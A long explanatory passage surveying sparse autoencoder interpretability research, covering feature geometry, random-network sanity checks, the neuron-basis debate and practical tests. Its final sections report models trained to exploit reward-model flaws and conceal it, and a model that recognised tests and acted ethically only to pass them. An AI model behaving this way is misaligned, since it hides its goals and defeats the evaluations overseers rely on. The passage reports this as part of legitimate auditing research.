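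Engels and colleagues grouped the latents in Bloom's GPT-2 sparse autoencoders by the similarity of their directions, then rebuilt activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. The days of the week lay on a circle in calendar order, as did the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also had circles for days and months. By editing activations, the researchers showed that both models use these circles to work out, for instance, which day comes two days after Monday.

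A dictionary has no compact way to represent a circle. Four latents, pointing both ways along two axes, can reconstruct any point on it, but most points need two of them at once. The sparsity penalty favors many latents spread around the circle, with one active at a time. With m evenly spaced directions, a point halfway between two of them has a squared error of sin²(180°/m), which is 0.19 for 7 latents, 0.05 for 14 and 0.01 for 28. Each doubling cuts the error by about three-quarters, so a larger dictionary can always reduce it by splitting the circle further. Bricken and colleagues had suspected that continuous features might behave like this.

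The paper set off a debate about what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues later clarified that the circular features they found are linear in one sense, because each lies in a plane that the model adds to its other features. They dispute the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. Superposition still holds in this account, but some features are planes instead of lines.

More recent evidence complicates the best example, the weekday circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the circle at a constant speed and found that the response in later layers changed little near each day and rapidly between days. Stating the time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, similar to the effect of phrases like "very rainy", while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters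 with almost nothing between them.

The weekday circle therefore seems to be seven separate states arranged in a ring. Seven latents might describe it quite well, but they would not capture the order of the days. Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, and a truly continuous quantity could still split into ever more latents.

### A comparison with neurons

Few people in 2024 checked whether latents were better than simpler alternatives at a defined task. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) did so in September, in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They tested whether a dictionary separates the model's information about a city's country from its information about the city's continent.

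The test copies latent or neuron values from one prompt into another. If some latents hold only the country, copying their values from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Toronto should make the model place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. For each method, a training procedure used 40 cities the model knew to choose which latents or neurons to copy. The score is the average of two accuracies, one for changing the intended fact and one for preserving the other. An edit that does nothing would score about 50.

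| Units copied | Score at layer 1 | Score at layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| directions learned with labels for this task | 94 | 94 |
| OpenAI's TopK dictionary | 73 | 70 |
| neurons | 71 | 73 |
| Apollo Research's two dictionaries | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |
| Bloom's dictionary | 43 | 64 |

These scores are for edits to the country, but edits to the continent gave similar scores. The "neurons" were the dimensions of the residual stream, the same weak baseline that Cunningham and colleagues had used in 2023. Only OpenAI's dictionary scored about as well as this baseline.

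The top row is an upper bound more than a fair comparison, because that method was trained on this exact task. It does show that directions separating the two facts exist and that the dictionaries failed to isolate them. Poor reconstruction may explain some of the failure. With Bloom's dictionary at layer 1, reconstruction alone removed about half of the model's knowledge about the cities. GPT-2 small is also an old, weak model, and the test covered only one pair of facts. Still, the result was disappointing for a method meant to find better units than neurons.

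Tests like this were rare. When Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reported disappointing results with probes in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (February 2025), they knew of only one other negative result on a practical task. Farrell and colleagues had found that suppressing latents was less effective than existing methods at making a model forget dangerous biology. Kantamneni and colleagues also listed three positive results, on removing bias from a classifier, finding faults in a model trained to predict human preferences, and stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in code). Each came from a single example, and the comparisons with other methods varied in rigour.

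### What could people have known earlier?

Google DeepMind's team made sparse dictionary learning its main focus in April 2024, and the largest dictionaries came out between May and July. A warning could have changed those plans only if someone could have run the test early enough.

| Problem | First reported | What the test required |
|---|---|---|
| splitting | October 2023 | dictionaries of several sizes for a tiny model |
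| merged concepts | suspected October 2023, demonstrated March 2024 | synthetic data |
| damaging errors | March 2024 | GPT-2 small and an open dictionary |
| circular features | May 2024 | GPT-2 small and an open dictionary |
| known concepts without a latent | May 2024 | large dictionaries for a capable model |
| absorption | September 2024 | synthetic data with four features |
| no advantage over neurons | September 2024 | GPT-2 small and open dictionaries |
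| nonlinear error | October 2024 | many dictionaries for the same layer |

Researchers could hardly have found two of these problems without the investment. They needed something like the Sonnet dictionaries to learn how coverage depends on a concept's frequency, and Engels, Smith and Tegmark used Gemma Scope's range of dictionary sizes to find that part of the error stayed constant across them.

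Other warning signs were already public. Anthropic's first paper described both splitting and the control with shuffled weights, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later took the warning from that control further. Neel Nanda, the head of Google DeepMind's team, and Joseph Bloom both commented on Gurnee's post before it came out, so Nanda already knew about the damaging errors when his team announced its focus on the method in April. Going ahead was still reasonable, since a flaw in a promising method is also a reason to work on it, and Nanda later co-wrote the Matryoshka paper.

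Absorption is the clearest example of a problem that researchers could have found earlier. In December 2022, Conjecture trained autoencoders on synthetic data in which some features tended to occur together. Making one feature occur only with another would have been a small change, but nobody seems to have published that experiment for almost two years. Absorption lets a dictionary reach the same reconstruction error with fewer active latents, so it looked like an improvement on the plots that researchers used to compare designs in 2024.

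Researchers could also have made the comparison with neurons sooner. Bloom's dictionary had been public since February, three months before the Sonnet paper, and the experiment needed only GPT-2 small and 40 cities.

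## Do the latents reflect what the model learned?

In 2023, researchers inferred that latents were the model's real features because people could understand them. The superposition hypothesis predicts that a language model stores its features as overlapping directions, and Cunningham and colleagues presented the sparse autoencoder as an attempt to identify those directions. Anthropic added that most of the properties its latents picked out, such as legal language and nutrition statements, were not visible in single neurons. The inference was natural, since a method built to find hidden features had returned thousands of latents that people could understand, while the neurons mostly made no sense.

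A latent can be readable for reasons unrelated to what the model learned. Text contains many distinct things that each occur rarely, such as the word "file" or a line of LaTeX, and any network that processes text may carry some of that structure into its activations. Since January 2025, several groups have tested whether readable latents are evidence of what the model learned by removing something the model or the dictionary is supposed to have learned and checking whether the results get worse.

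### Networks that have learned nothing

Bricken and colleagues had already found that a one-layer model with shuffled weights gave latents with higher automated scores than the real model did. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended this control to Pythia models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

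| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| trained | nothing |
| re-randomised | every weight, drawn afresh with the mean and variance of the trained matrix |
| re-randomised, embeddings kept | every weight except those that convert tokens to vectors and back |
| step 0 | every weight, as it stood before training began |
| control | each token's vector, which changes every time the token appears; the other weights are the trained ones |

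Each autoencoder had 64 latents for every dimension of the residual stream, kept 32 latents active per token, and trained on 100 million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 random latents from each autoencoder and judged whether the descriptions matched marked tokens, a test called fuzzing.

The trained model and the three random ones got similar scores, and all four were far from the control. The pattern was broadly the same on the usual measures of reconstruction. The model's loss when it runs on the reconstruction is not a useful measure for random networks, because they predict text very badly anyway.

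Random networks may do so well because they preserve sparse structure already present in their input. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zero values recording what is in the text, and D holds a direction for each entry. A random matrix W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so a dictionary can still recover z. In a toy example, Heap and colleagues found that the sparse structure also survived a random network with nonlinear layers. The control destroys this structure at the start, because a token has no consistent vector for a latent to respond to.

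The result casts more doubt on the score than on the latents. A description scores well on fuzzing if it names the right words, and a latent that fires only on "file" is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues therefore also used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity spreads across tokens. A latent that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones, whose latents remained tied to single words at every depth. The team noted that entropy does not measure abstraction directly, but latents with such low entropy are unlikely to be as abstract as Sonnet's latent for errors in code.

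A dictionary for a trained model therefore captures something the model learned, but its average interpretability score isn't evidence of this. The most doubtful latents are those that fire on a single token, since a dictionary for an untrained network would probably contain similar ones.

Other methods have the same weakness. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, list probes, feature attribution and even causal analyses among the techniques that can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They want researchers to test every explanation against explicit alternatives. They also ask whether interpretability questions have a single correct answer,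 and they consider this critical to understanding the field's false discoveries.

### Dictionaries with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) altered the dictionary rather than the language model. They began with synthetic data, as Conjecture had in December 2022. Conjecture had used two directions per dimension, but Korznikov and colleagues used 32 (3,200 directions in 100 dimensions), because real dictionaries often have 32 or more latents per dimension. Each data point had about 20 active directions, and the autoencoders were correctly set to match, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time.

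When every direction was equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs explained roughly 70% of the variance but found almost none of the 3,200 directions. BatchTopK matched only 3 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Plain TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the task was solvable.

The team then made the frequencies uneven, as they are in language, ranging from about one data point in 16 to three in a million. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Templeton and colleagues had seen the same bias in Sonnet's dictionaries, which lacked latents for rare concepts.

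A dictionary can explain most of the variance even when its directions are wrong. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one closest to any given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it, and so accounts for about 12% of its squared length. If each further direction removed 12% of what was left, 20 directions would account for about 92%. An encoder that chooses all its latents in one step cannot choose them this well, but it can reach 71% without finding the true directions.

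The synthetic data probably had more directions active at once, relative to the number of dimensions, than real activations do. The number of active directions was a fifth of the number of dimensions, while the team's own dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B use 80 to 320 latents in 2,304 dimensions. The recovery rates are therefore a poor estimate for Gemma Scope or any other real dictionary, but they do show that a good reconstruction is not a reliable sign that the directions are right.

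Nobody knows the true directions in Gemma 2 2B, so for that model the team compared normal dictionaries with ones whose training was restricted. One kind had fixed random decoder directions, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a third, the decoder directions started out random and could turn by at most 37 degrees. Training adjusted everything else as usual.

| Measure | Handicapped dictionaries | Normal dictionaries |
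|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted dictionaries can still learn more than the word "random" suggests. A dictionary with fixed directions still learns when each latent should activate, and its interpretation and detection scores depend mainly on that. If a direction can turn by 37 degrees, it can combine 0.8 of its random starting direction with 0.6 of a learned, perpendicular one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity with a real feature can then reach 0.6, while the similarity between two random directions in the same space is almost always close to 0.

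So the experiment shows that full training barely raises scores on four standard measures. It doesn't show that random latents are as good as learned ones, and Korznikov and colleagues don't claim that it does. But high scores on these measures can no longer count as evidence that a published dictionary captures real features. The evidence is stronger for individual latents that researchers have checked in several ways, as Bricken and colleagues did for the latent that responds to Arabic script.

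### Two runs on the same data

If a dictionary finds the features a model really has, a second training run should find them again. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by changing only the random starting weights of the autoencoder. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, trained on the same MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30% of their latents.

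This seems to conflict with the median correlation of 0.72 that Bricken and colleagues reported between matched latents from two different transformers. But their dictionaries were 32 times smaller, and they used a looser standard, matching each latent with the one in the other dictionary that behaved most like it.

The low overlap has two possible explanations. One is that the layer has a much larger set of features, and each run finds a different part of it. If each run found a random 131,000 features and 30% of them reappeared in the other run, then 131,000 would be about 30% of the total, and the layer would have about 440,000 features. The true number would be higher, because both runs would find the common features first. The other explanation is that the layer has no fixed set of features, and each run divides the activations in one of many equally good ways. The overlap alone doesn't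 show which explanation is right.

Paulo and Belrose also found that L1 autoencoders agreed across runs more than TopK autoencoders did, even at the same sparsity. This fits poorly with the synthetic results, where TopK recovered true directions far better than the other designs tested, although Korznikov and colleagues did not test L1 autoencoders there.

The absence of a latent from one dictionary is weak evidence about the model. If someone searches for a latent about deception and finds none, a dictionary from another training run might still contain one. A latent that appears in several runs is a safer basis for a claim about the model, though it may still reflect the text more than anything the model learned from it.

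### Were the neurons tangled in the first place?

These tests measure whether autoencoders find hidden features. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most of what researchers wanted to find was never hidden. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper whose examples persuaded much of the field that networks mix unrelated things, and now thinks he and his colleagues misread those examples.

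One of those examples was the neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responds to cats and cars, which seemed to have nothing in common. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now says the neuron detects a V shape found in both. Another was the car signal that seemed to spread over a group of dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata reports that nothing in the later layers reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

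He also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that have since become standard, keeping the model's size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% of those in the retrained model's last layer were. He trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as a single neuron for all kinds of cars. If networks save space by superposition, those neurons should have mixed unrelated things.

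For language models, Cammarata's evidence is more tentative. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be a single job that had grown. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another seemed to combine the Titanic with unrelated text, but it was often predicting that the next word would be "boat".

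These figures are not directly comparable with the 2023 results, in which the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' model scored 0 out of 14. The 2023 rating gave weak activations as much weight as strong ones, and it covered a one-layer model. Counting poles also makes the task easier, since a neuron that means one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles. Cammarata warns that the percentage depends on the threshold for ignoring weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis.

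The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so a different explanation for these neurons would not rule out superposition elsewhere. But Cammarata's argument removes some of the best-known evidence that real networks use superposition, which leaves the hypothesis less well supported than it seemed in 2023.

### Better evidence from language models

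In November, Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire published measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts, which uses only some groups of its neurons (the experts) on each token. When they silenced the 92.2% of expert neurons that were least active on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single function or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents described the neurons, and a judge model using these descriptions was 95% accurate at telling text that activates a neuron from random text.

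Random text is an easy comparison because even a vague description can exclude most of it. A harder test replaced a neuron's strong activations, token by token, with values predicted from its description. The predicted values repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that such a replacement could repair. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

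Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. A neuron in an MLP layer always adds the same vector, multiplied by its activation. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the Gospels. The inputs look unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

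They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, and it excludes neurons that respond to unrelated inputs one at a time. Someone who wants to predict when a neuron will fire still has to account for those. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still follow how the model recalled it.

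Earlier in the year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder latents, and used the neurons to trace circuits. This weakens a practical argument for dictionaries, that only latents give explanations short enough to read. Interest in neurons has also spread to shared tools. On 9 November, Neuronpedia announced in *The Residual Stream* (2026) pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models.

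### The objections

Cammarata's essay drew sharp criticism, some of it reported in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Hilton's objection would hold even if every neuron had one meaning, because knowing what each neuron means does not explain how millions of them work together.

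inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested how Goodfire's sparsity result changes with scale. The pseudonymous group took 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep active per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. The number rose with size in all four families of ordinary models the group tested, though only 1.4-fold in one of them.

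Even in Goodfire's own model, the result depends on which neurons one counts. Tigges and colleagues left one always-on expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Single neurons may still have clear meanings, which the group plans to test next, but someone explaining one prediction of a large model may have to work through hundreds of thousands of them.

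Evidence from image models is also mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, neurons explain the network less completely and less understandably than principal components do. This may not contradict Cammarata, who credits clean neurons to architectural improvements made after AlexNet, but his claim would then apply only to newer designs.

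Another objection concerns the text researchers use to test their descriptions. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised Goodfire's work but reminded readers that the field set out to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody had foreseen. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may fail in those situations, and so may a description of a latent.

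### What happens to the dictionaries already trained?

Whether the latents reflect what the model learned depends partly on where in the model the dictionary was meant to work. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the MLP neurons, because the need for compression is much greater in the residual stream and superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

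If Linsefors is right, dictionaries for MLP activations have lost most of their purpose, including the one that made the method famous in 2023. The dictionaries for Sonnet and GPT-4 describe the residual stream, which has no neurons of its own, but a researcher could still follow what each neuron adds to the stream instead of training a dictionary on the total. Most of the Sonnet latents that Templeton and colleagues sampled did not closely match any single neuron in an earlier layer. This could mean either that the latents represent concepts that many neurons write to the stream together, or that they are by-products of the autoencoder's training.

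There may also be no correct list of features, for neurons or latents. Suppose a model's vector for "poodle" is the sum of its vectors for "dog" and "curly-haired", and later layers use all three directions. A dictionary can rebuild the activation from "poodle" alone, or from "dog" and "curly-haired", but not from all three at full strength, because they would add up to twice the activation. Any accurate reconstruction therefore has to leave out some of what the model uses, and two training runs could learn different dictionaries without either being wrong.

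That would end the hope of proving a model safe by checking every entry in its dictionary, and it would make the number of features in a model meaningless. It would matter much less to someone who uses latents to find hypotheses. A latent can suggest a pattern nobody had thought of, and the researcher can then check the pattern on new text, clamp the latent to see whether the output changes as expected, and look for a similar latent in a second dictionary. Sam Marks's view of the autoencoder as a fancy way of clustering activations requires no more than this, since clusters can be useful without being the only correct ones.

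Neurons are now an alternative to dictionary latents, and they need no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. With a dictionary, researchers can still choose how finely to divide a model's activity, whereas the model's design fixes the number of neurons.

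## Did sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods on practical tasks?

Simpler methods matched or beat sparse autoencoders on most practical tasks with a clear target and a fair comparison. For example, prompting easily outperformed them at steering on AxBench. Sparse autoencoders have a better record at discovery, where nobody knows in advance what to look for, and Anthropic still uses them to investigate its own models.

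### Removing a gender cue

The best early result came in March 2024, when Marks, Rager and colleagues, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used latents to make a classifier ignore gender without labels that separated gender from profession. They trained the classifier on activations from the smallest Pythia model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier that detected only gender would have scored perfectly on it. The usual remedy is to add biographies of female professors and male nurses, but the team assumed none were available.

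They first had to find out which latents the classifier relied on. The direct way is to set one latent to zero, run the model again and see how much the output changes, but their dictionaries had hundreds of thousands of latents. A gradient gives an estimate for many of them at once:

effect of removal ≈ −a × (∂m/∂a)

Here m is the classifier's score for "nurse" and a is the latent's value. If a latent for "she" has the value 2.0 and the score rises by 0.5 for each unit of the latent, removing the latent should lower the score by about 1.0. To make this estimate more accurate, the team took the gradient at ten points between zero and the latent's actual value.

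The influential latents and the connections between them form what Marks and colleagues call a sparse feature circuit. A person then reads what each latent in the circuit responds to and removes those that have nothing to do with the task. The team named this procedure SHIFT and tested it on data with equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Accuracy on the worst group |
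|---|---|---|---|
| original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| concept bottleneck, which classifies text by its similarity to a list of concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining the classifier | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| removing neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| removing latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
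| classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%. With retraining, SHIFT almost equalled a classifier trained on balanced data, which the team had ruled out for SHIFT. A person who chose latents by reading them also did at least as well as a procedure that chose them using gender labels. Neurons did much worse, even when chosen with those labels, but many of these "neurons" were single coordinates of the model's vectors, a weak baseline that other early studies had also used.

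The same paper found that a circuit of fewer than 100 nodes could explain most of the model's ability to make a verb agree with its subject, while about 1,500 neurons explained only half. Those nodes included the dictionaries' reconstruction errors as well as latents. Leaving out the errors in the residual stream badly disrupted the model, so the readable latents could not explain the ability on their own.

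Deleting gendered words from the biographies, a much simpler method, later turned out to do well on the gender task too. Marks accepted in 2025 that the task had been easier than expected, and became less confident that SHIFT would work on a more complicated cue. He still thought it was sound to argue that someone who knows about an unwanted cue can remove it through the latents without any data that isolates it. Deleting words needs no such data either, but it works only when the cue lies in particular words. It would not help, for example, if a model learned to tell people what they already believe instead of what it takes to be true.

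One reader asked Marks whether this situation would arise in practice, since people willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could put that work into creating the missing data. They plainly could for professors and nurses, but it is harder to see how they would when the people writing the labels share the mistaken belief.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on detecting requests for harmful help, a task that a real monitoring system might have to do. A dense probe uses every number in the activation, so it may pick up incidental cues in its training data. The team thought a sparse probe, built from a few latents, would be more likely to rely on the concepts that matter and so work better on unfamiliar prompts.

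They therefore tested the probes on prompts unlike those used in training. Some harmful requests were disguised, and some harmless ones contained text that looked harmful. The test prompts came from other sources and used disguises that were not in the training set. The training set had 4,046 examples and this test set had 3,850. The activations came from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

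Dense probes were nearly perfect, even on the changed prompts. No single latent could fit the training data, but a set of about 20 could. That set also did well on new prompts of the same kinds as the training data, but it did distinctly worse than the dense probe on the changed prompts. Fine-tuning the dictionaries on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained dense probes on the dictionary's reconstructions of the activations, and these were significantly worse on the changed prompts as well. So the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information, and a better choice of latents could not have recovered it.

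The dense probes were almost perfect, so an autoencoder could at best have tied with them. Smith and colleagues had taken this into account, and would have counted it as a good sign if the latents had come close while working in a different way. They could not tell why the latents fell short. Gemma may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the dictionary may be working as intended while the probe combines many concepts. Or Gemma may have a concept that the dictionary failed to learn. In either case, the probe is better for catching harmful requests.

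### Scarce, noisy and shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues had published a much broader test a month earlier. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task, they ranked the latents by how much their average values differed between the two classes, kept the top 16 or 128, and trained a probe on them. They used Gemma Scope dictionaries for their main results and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

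Someone who tries many sparse autoencoders and reports the best test score will sometimes beat the baseline by luck. To avoid this, the team imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, picks whichever does best on validation data, and then uses it on the test data. They then added sparse autoencoder probes to the options and checked whether the test results improved.

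With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding an option can lower performance because the method that scores best on the validation data sometimes scores worse than another method on the test data.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected latents to be more useful when data was poor, since a probe that starts from meaningful concepts should need fewer examples. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and separately flipped up to half the labels. Autoencoders gave no meaningful advantage on average in any of these conditions. The practitioner chose autoencoders for up to 40 tasks in some conditions, so they had a fair chance to help.

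For label noise, the validation data was unreliable too, so the team compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. They made the same comparison on eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because they were in a different language or had cartoon characters in place of historical figures. Logistic regression generalised better on these eight tasks, as Google DeepMind had also found.

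On three of these eight tasks, the team looked into why the latents did badly. One probe had to detect the phrase "living room". Its top eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for objects used in scientific experiments. OpenAI's o1 model ranked the latents by relevance from their descriptions. Keeping only the top one raised the probe's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, by 0.024. The same pruning raised the AUC of a probe for logical entailment by 0.052. Readable latents can therefore help someone repair a probe, but the gains here were small, and irrelevant latents explain only part of the problem.

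Sparse autoencoders were also disappointing at unlearning, which means making a model forget something while leaving its other abilities intact. Farrell and colleagues showed this in their work on dangerous biology. SAEBench later adapted their experiment as one of its tests, so designers of new dictionaries can measure whether they are doing better. Smith and colleagues found more promising signs for unlearning in image generators.

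### Is a probe a fair test of a dictionary?

Marks thought Google DeepMind had drawn the wrong lesson from its probing experiments. He argued that even if a dictionary broke activations into understandable parts with nothing missing, a probe that used only a few of those parts might generalise no better than a dense one. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which is a question about classification rather than sparse autoencoders. He considered the negative result valuable, but thought it counted against interpretability in general as much as against this method. He would accept a test in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use, as in SHIFT, as fair.

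Neel Nanda replied that probing was only one of his reasons for changing his mind, along with the known flaws in dictionaries and the shortage of convincing successes. He argued that if autoencoders were supposed to be useful, they should be useful for detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy if they had performed slightly worse than the dense probe, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the dictionaries had not found the right concepts. He added that his team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

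Marks is right about the sparse probes, because a good dictionary does not guarantee that a few of its latents will generalise well. But his argument does not apply to the probes trained on the full reconstruction. Those probes could use everything the dictionary had kept, so if nothing was missing, they should have done as well as probes on the original activation. They did worse, which is evidence against the dictionary itself.

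The exchange also showed that the answer depends on what counts as a rival method. Marks does not regard a linear probe as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. He concludes that a task did not need interpretability if such a probe beats an autoencoder on it. A tie between an autoencoder and another interpretability method does not count against interpretability, but it does mean the autoencoder deserves less of the credit.

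### Finding what nobody was looking for

While preparing their harmful-request data, Smith and colleagues used sparse probes to find a fault in it. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections with small formatting differences, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets, so a probe could have scored well by learning these differences. The latents made the problem easy to see, and the team cleaned up the data before running the comparison. The cleanup slightly favoured the dense probes, which might otherwise have learned the formatting.

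The team thought it could probably have found the fault without an autoencoder, given more time. Kantamneni and colleagues had reached a similar view after using latents to look for misleading cues and wrong labels in their datasets. The latents found such problems, but so did improved baselines. An autoencoder may still save time if someone has already trained one for the model.

Other discoveries concern the language models themselves. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says autoencoders revealed that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and helped researchers discover that models plan ahead. For example, after writing a line ending in "grab it", Claude Haiku 3.5 represented "rabbit" as a possible ending for the next line before it began writing that line. Smith and colleagues also mention work that uses latents to suggest hypotheses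 about labelled collections of text.

These successes are harder to compare with alternatives because a discovery is harder to score than a classifier. A member of Google DeepMind's team wrote in the discussion with Marks that it was still unclear whether autoencoders generate better hypotheses than other techniques. Some of those techniques need no access to a model's internals, and some avoid the large amount of compute needed to train a dictionary first.

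### Auditing games

An auditing game makes discovery easier to measure. One group trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another group, which doesn't know the goal, tries to find it. Google DeepMind says autoencoders have proved useful for extracting hidden goals, among other things. But Marks, who helped run the best-known game, noted that searching the training data by meaning also worked well.

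*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used the same game to test AI auditors. The auditors investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on invented documents claiming that reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, share 52 quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of these quirks and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws.

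An earlier Anthropic study found that AI auditors succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained without those documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worried that the successful autoencoder had served as a complicated search engine for incriminating text, so they trained a new one on general data only. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes, which could help an auditor notice one of the model's odd habits, but none for the idea of reward-model flaws that connected the habits. Giving auditors this autoencoder did not reliably raise their success rate, whatever other tools they had.

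The team's new method, the natural language autoencoder, did help, even when auditors could not see the training data. It had an advantage because it started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it already contained some information about the documents. But auditors also did well without any view of the model's internals when they could search only the data from its first stage of training, which included the documents. Those who could search all the training data did worse because they mostly looked in the later stages.

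Searching the training data doesn't always work, though, because outside auditors may not have access to it and a model can infer something that no single document contains. A tool for examining a model's internals would be most valuable in those cases, but this autoencoder failed in them.

### Use in real assessments

Anthropic has also used interpretability to assess models before release. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from the model's activations, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind pointed out that the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and that autoencoders did not beat it despite the effort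 the field had put into them.

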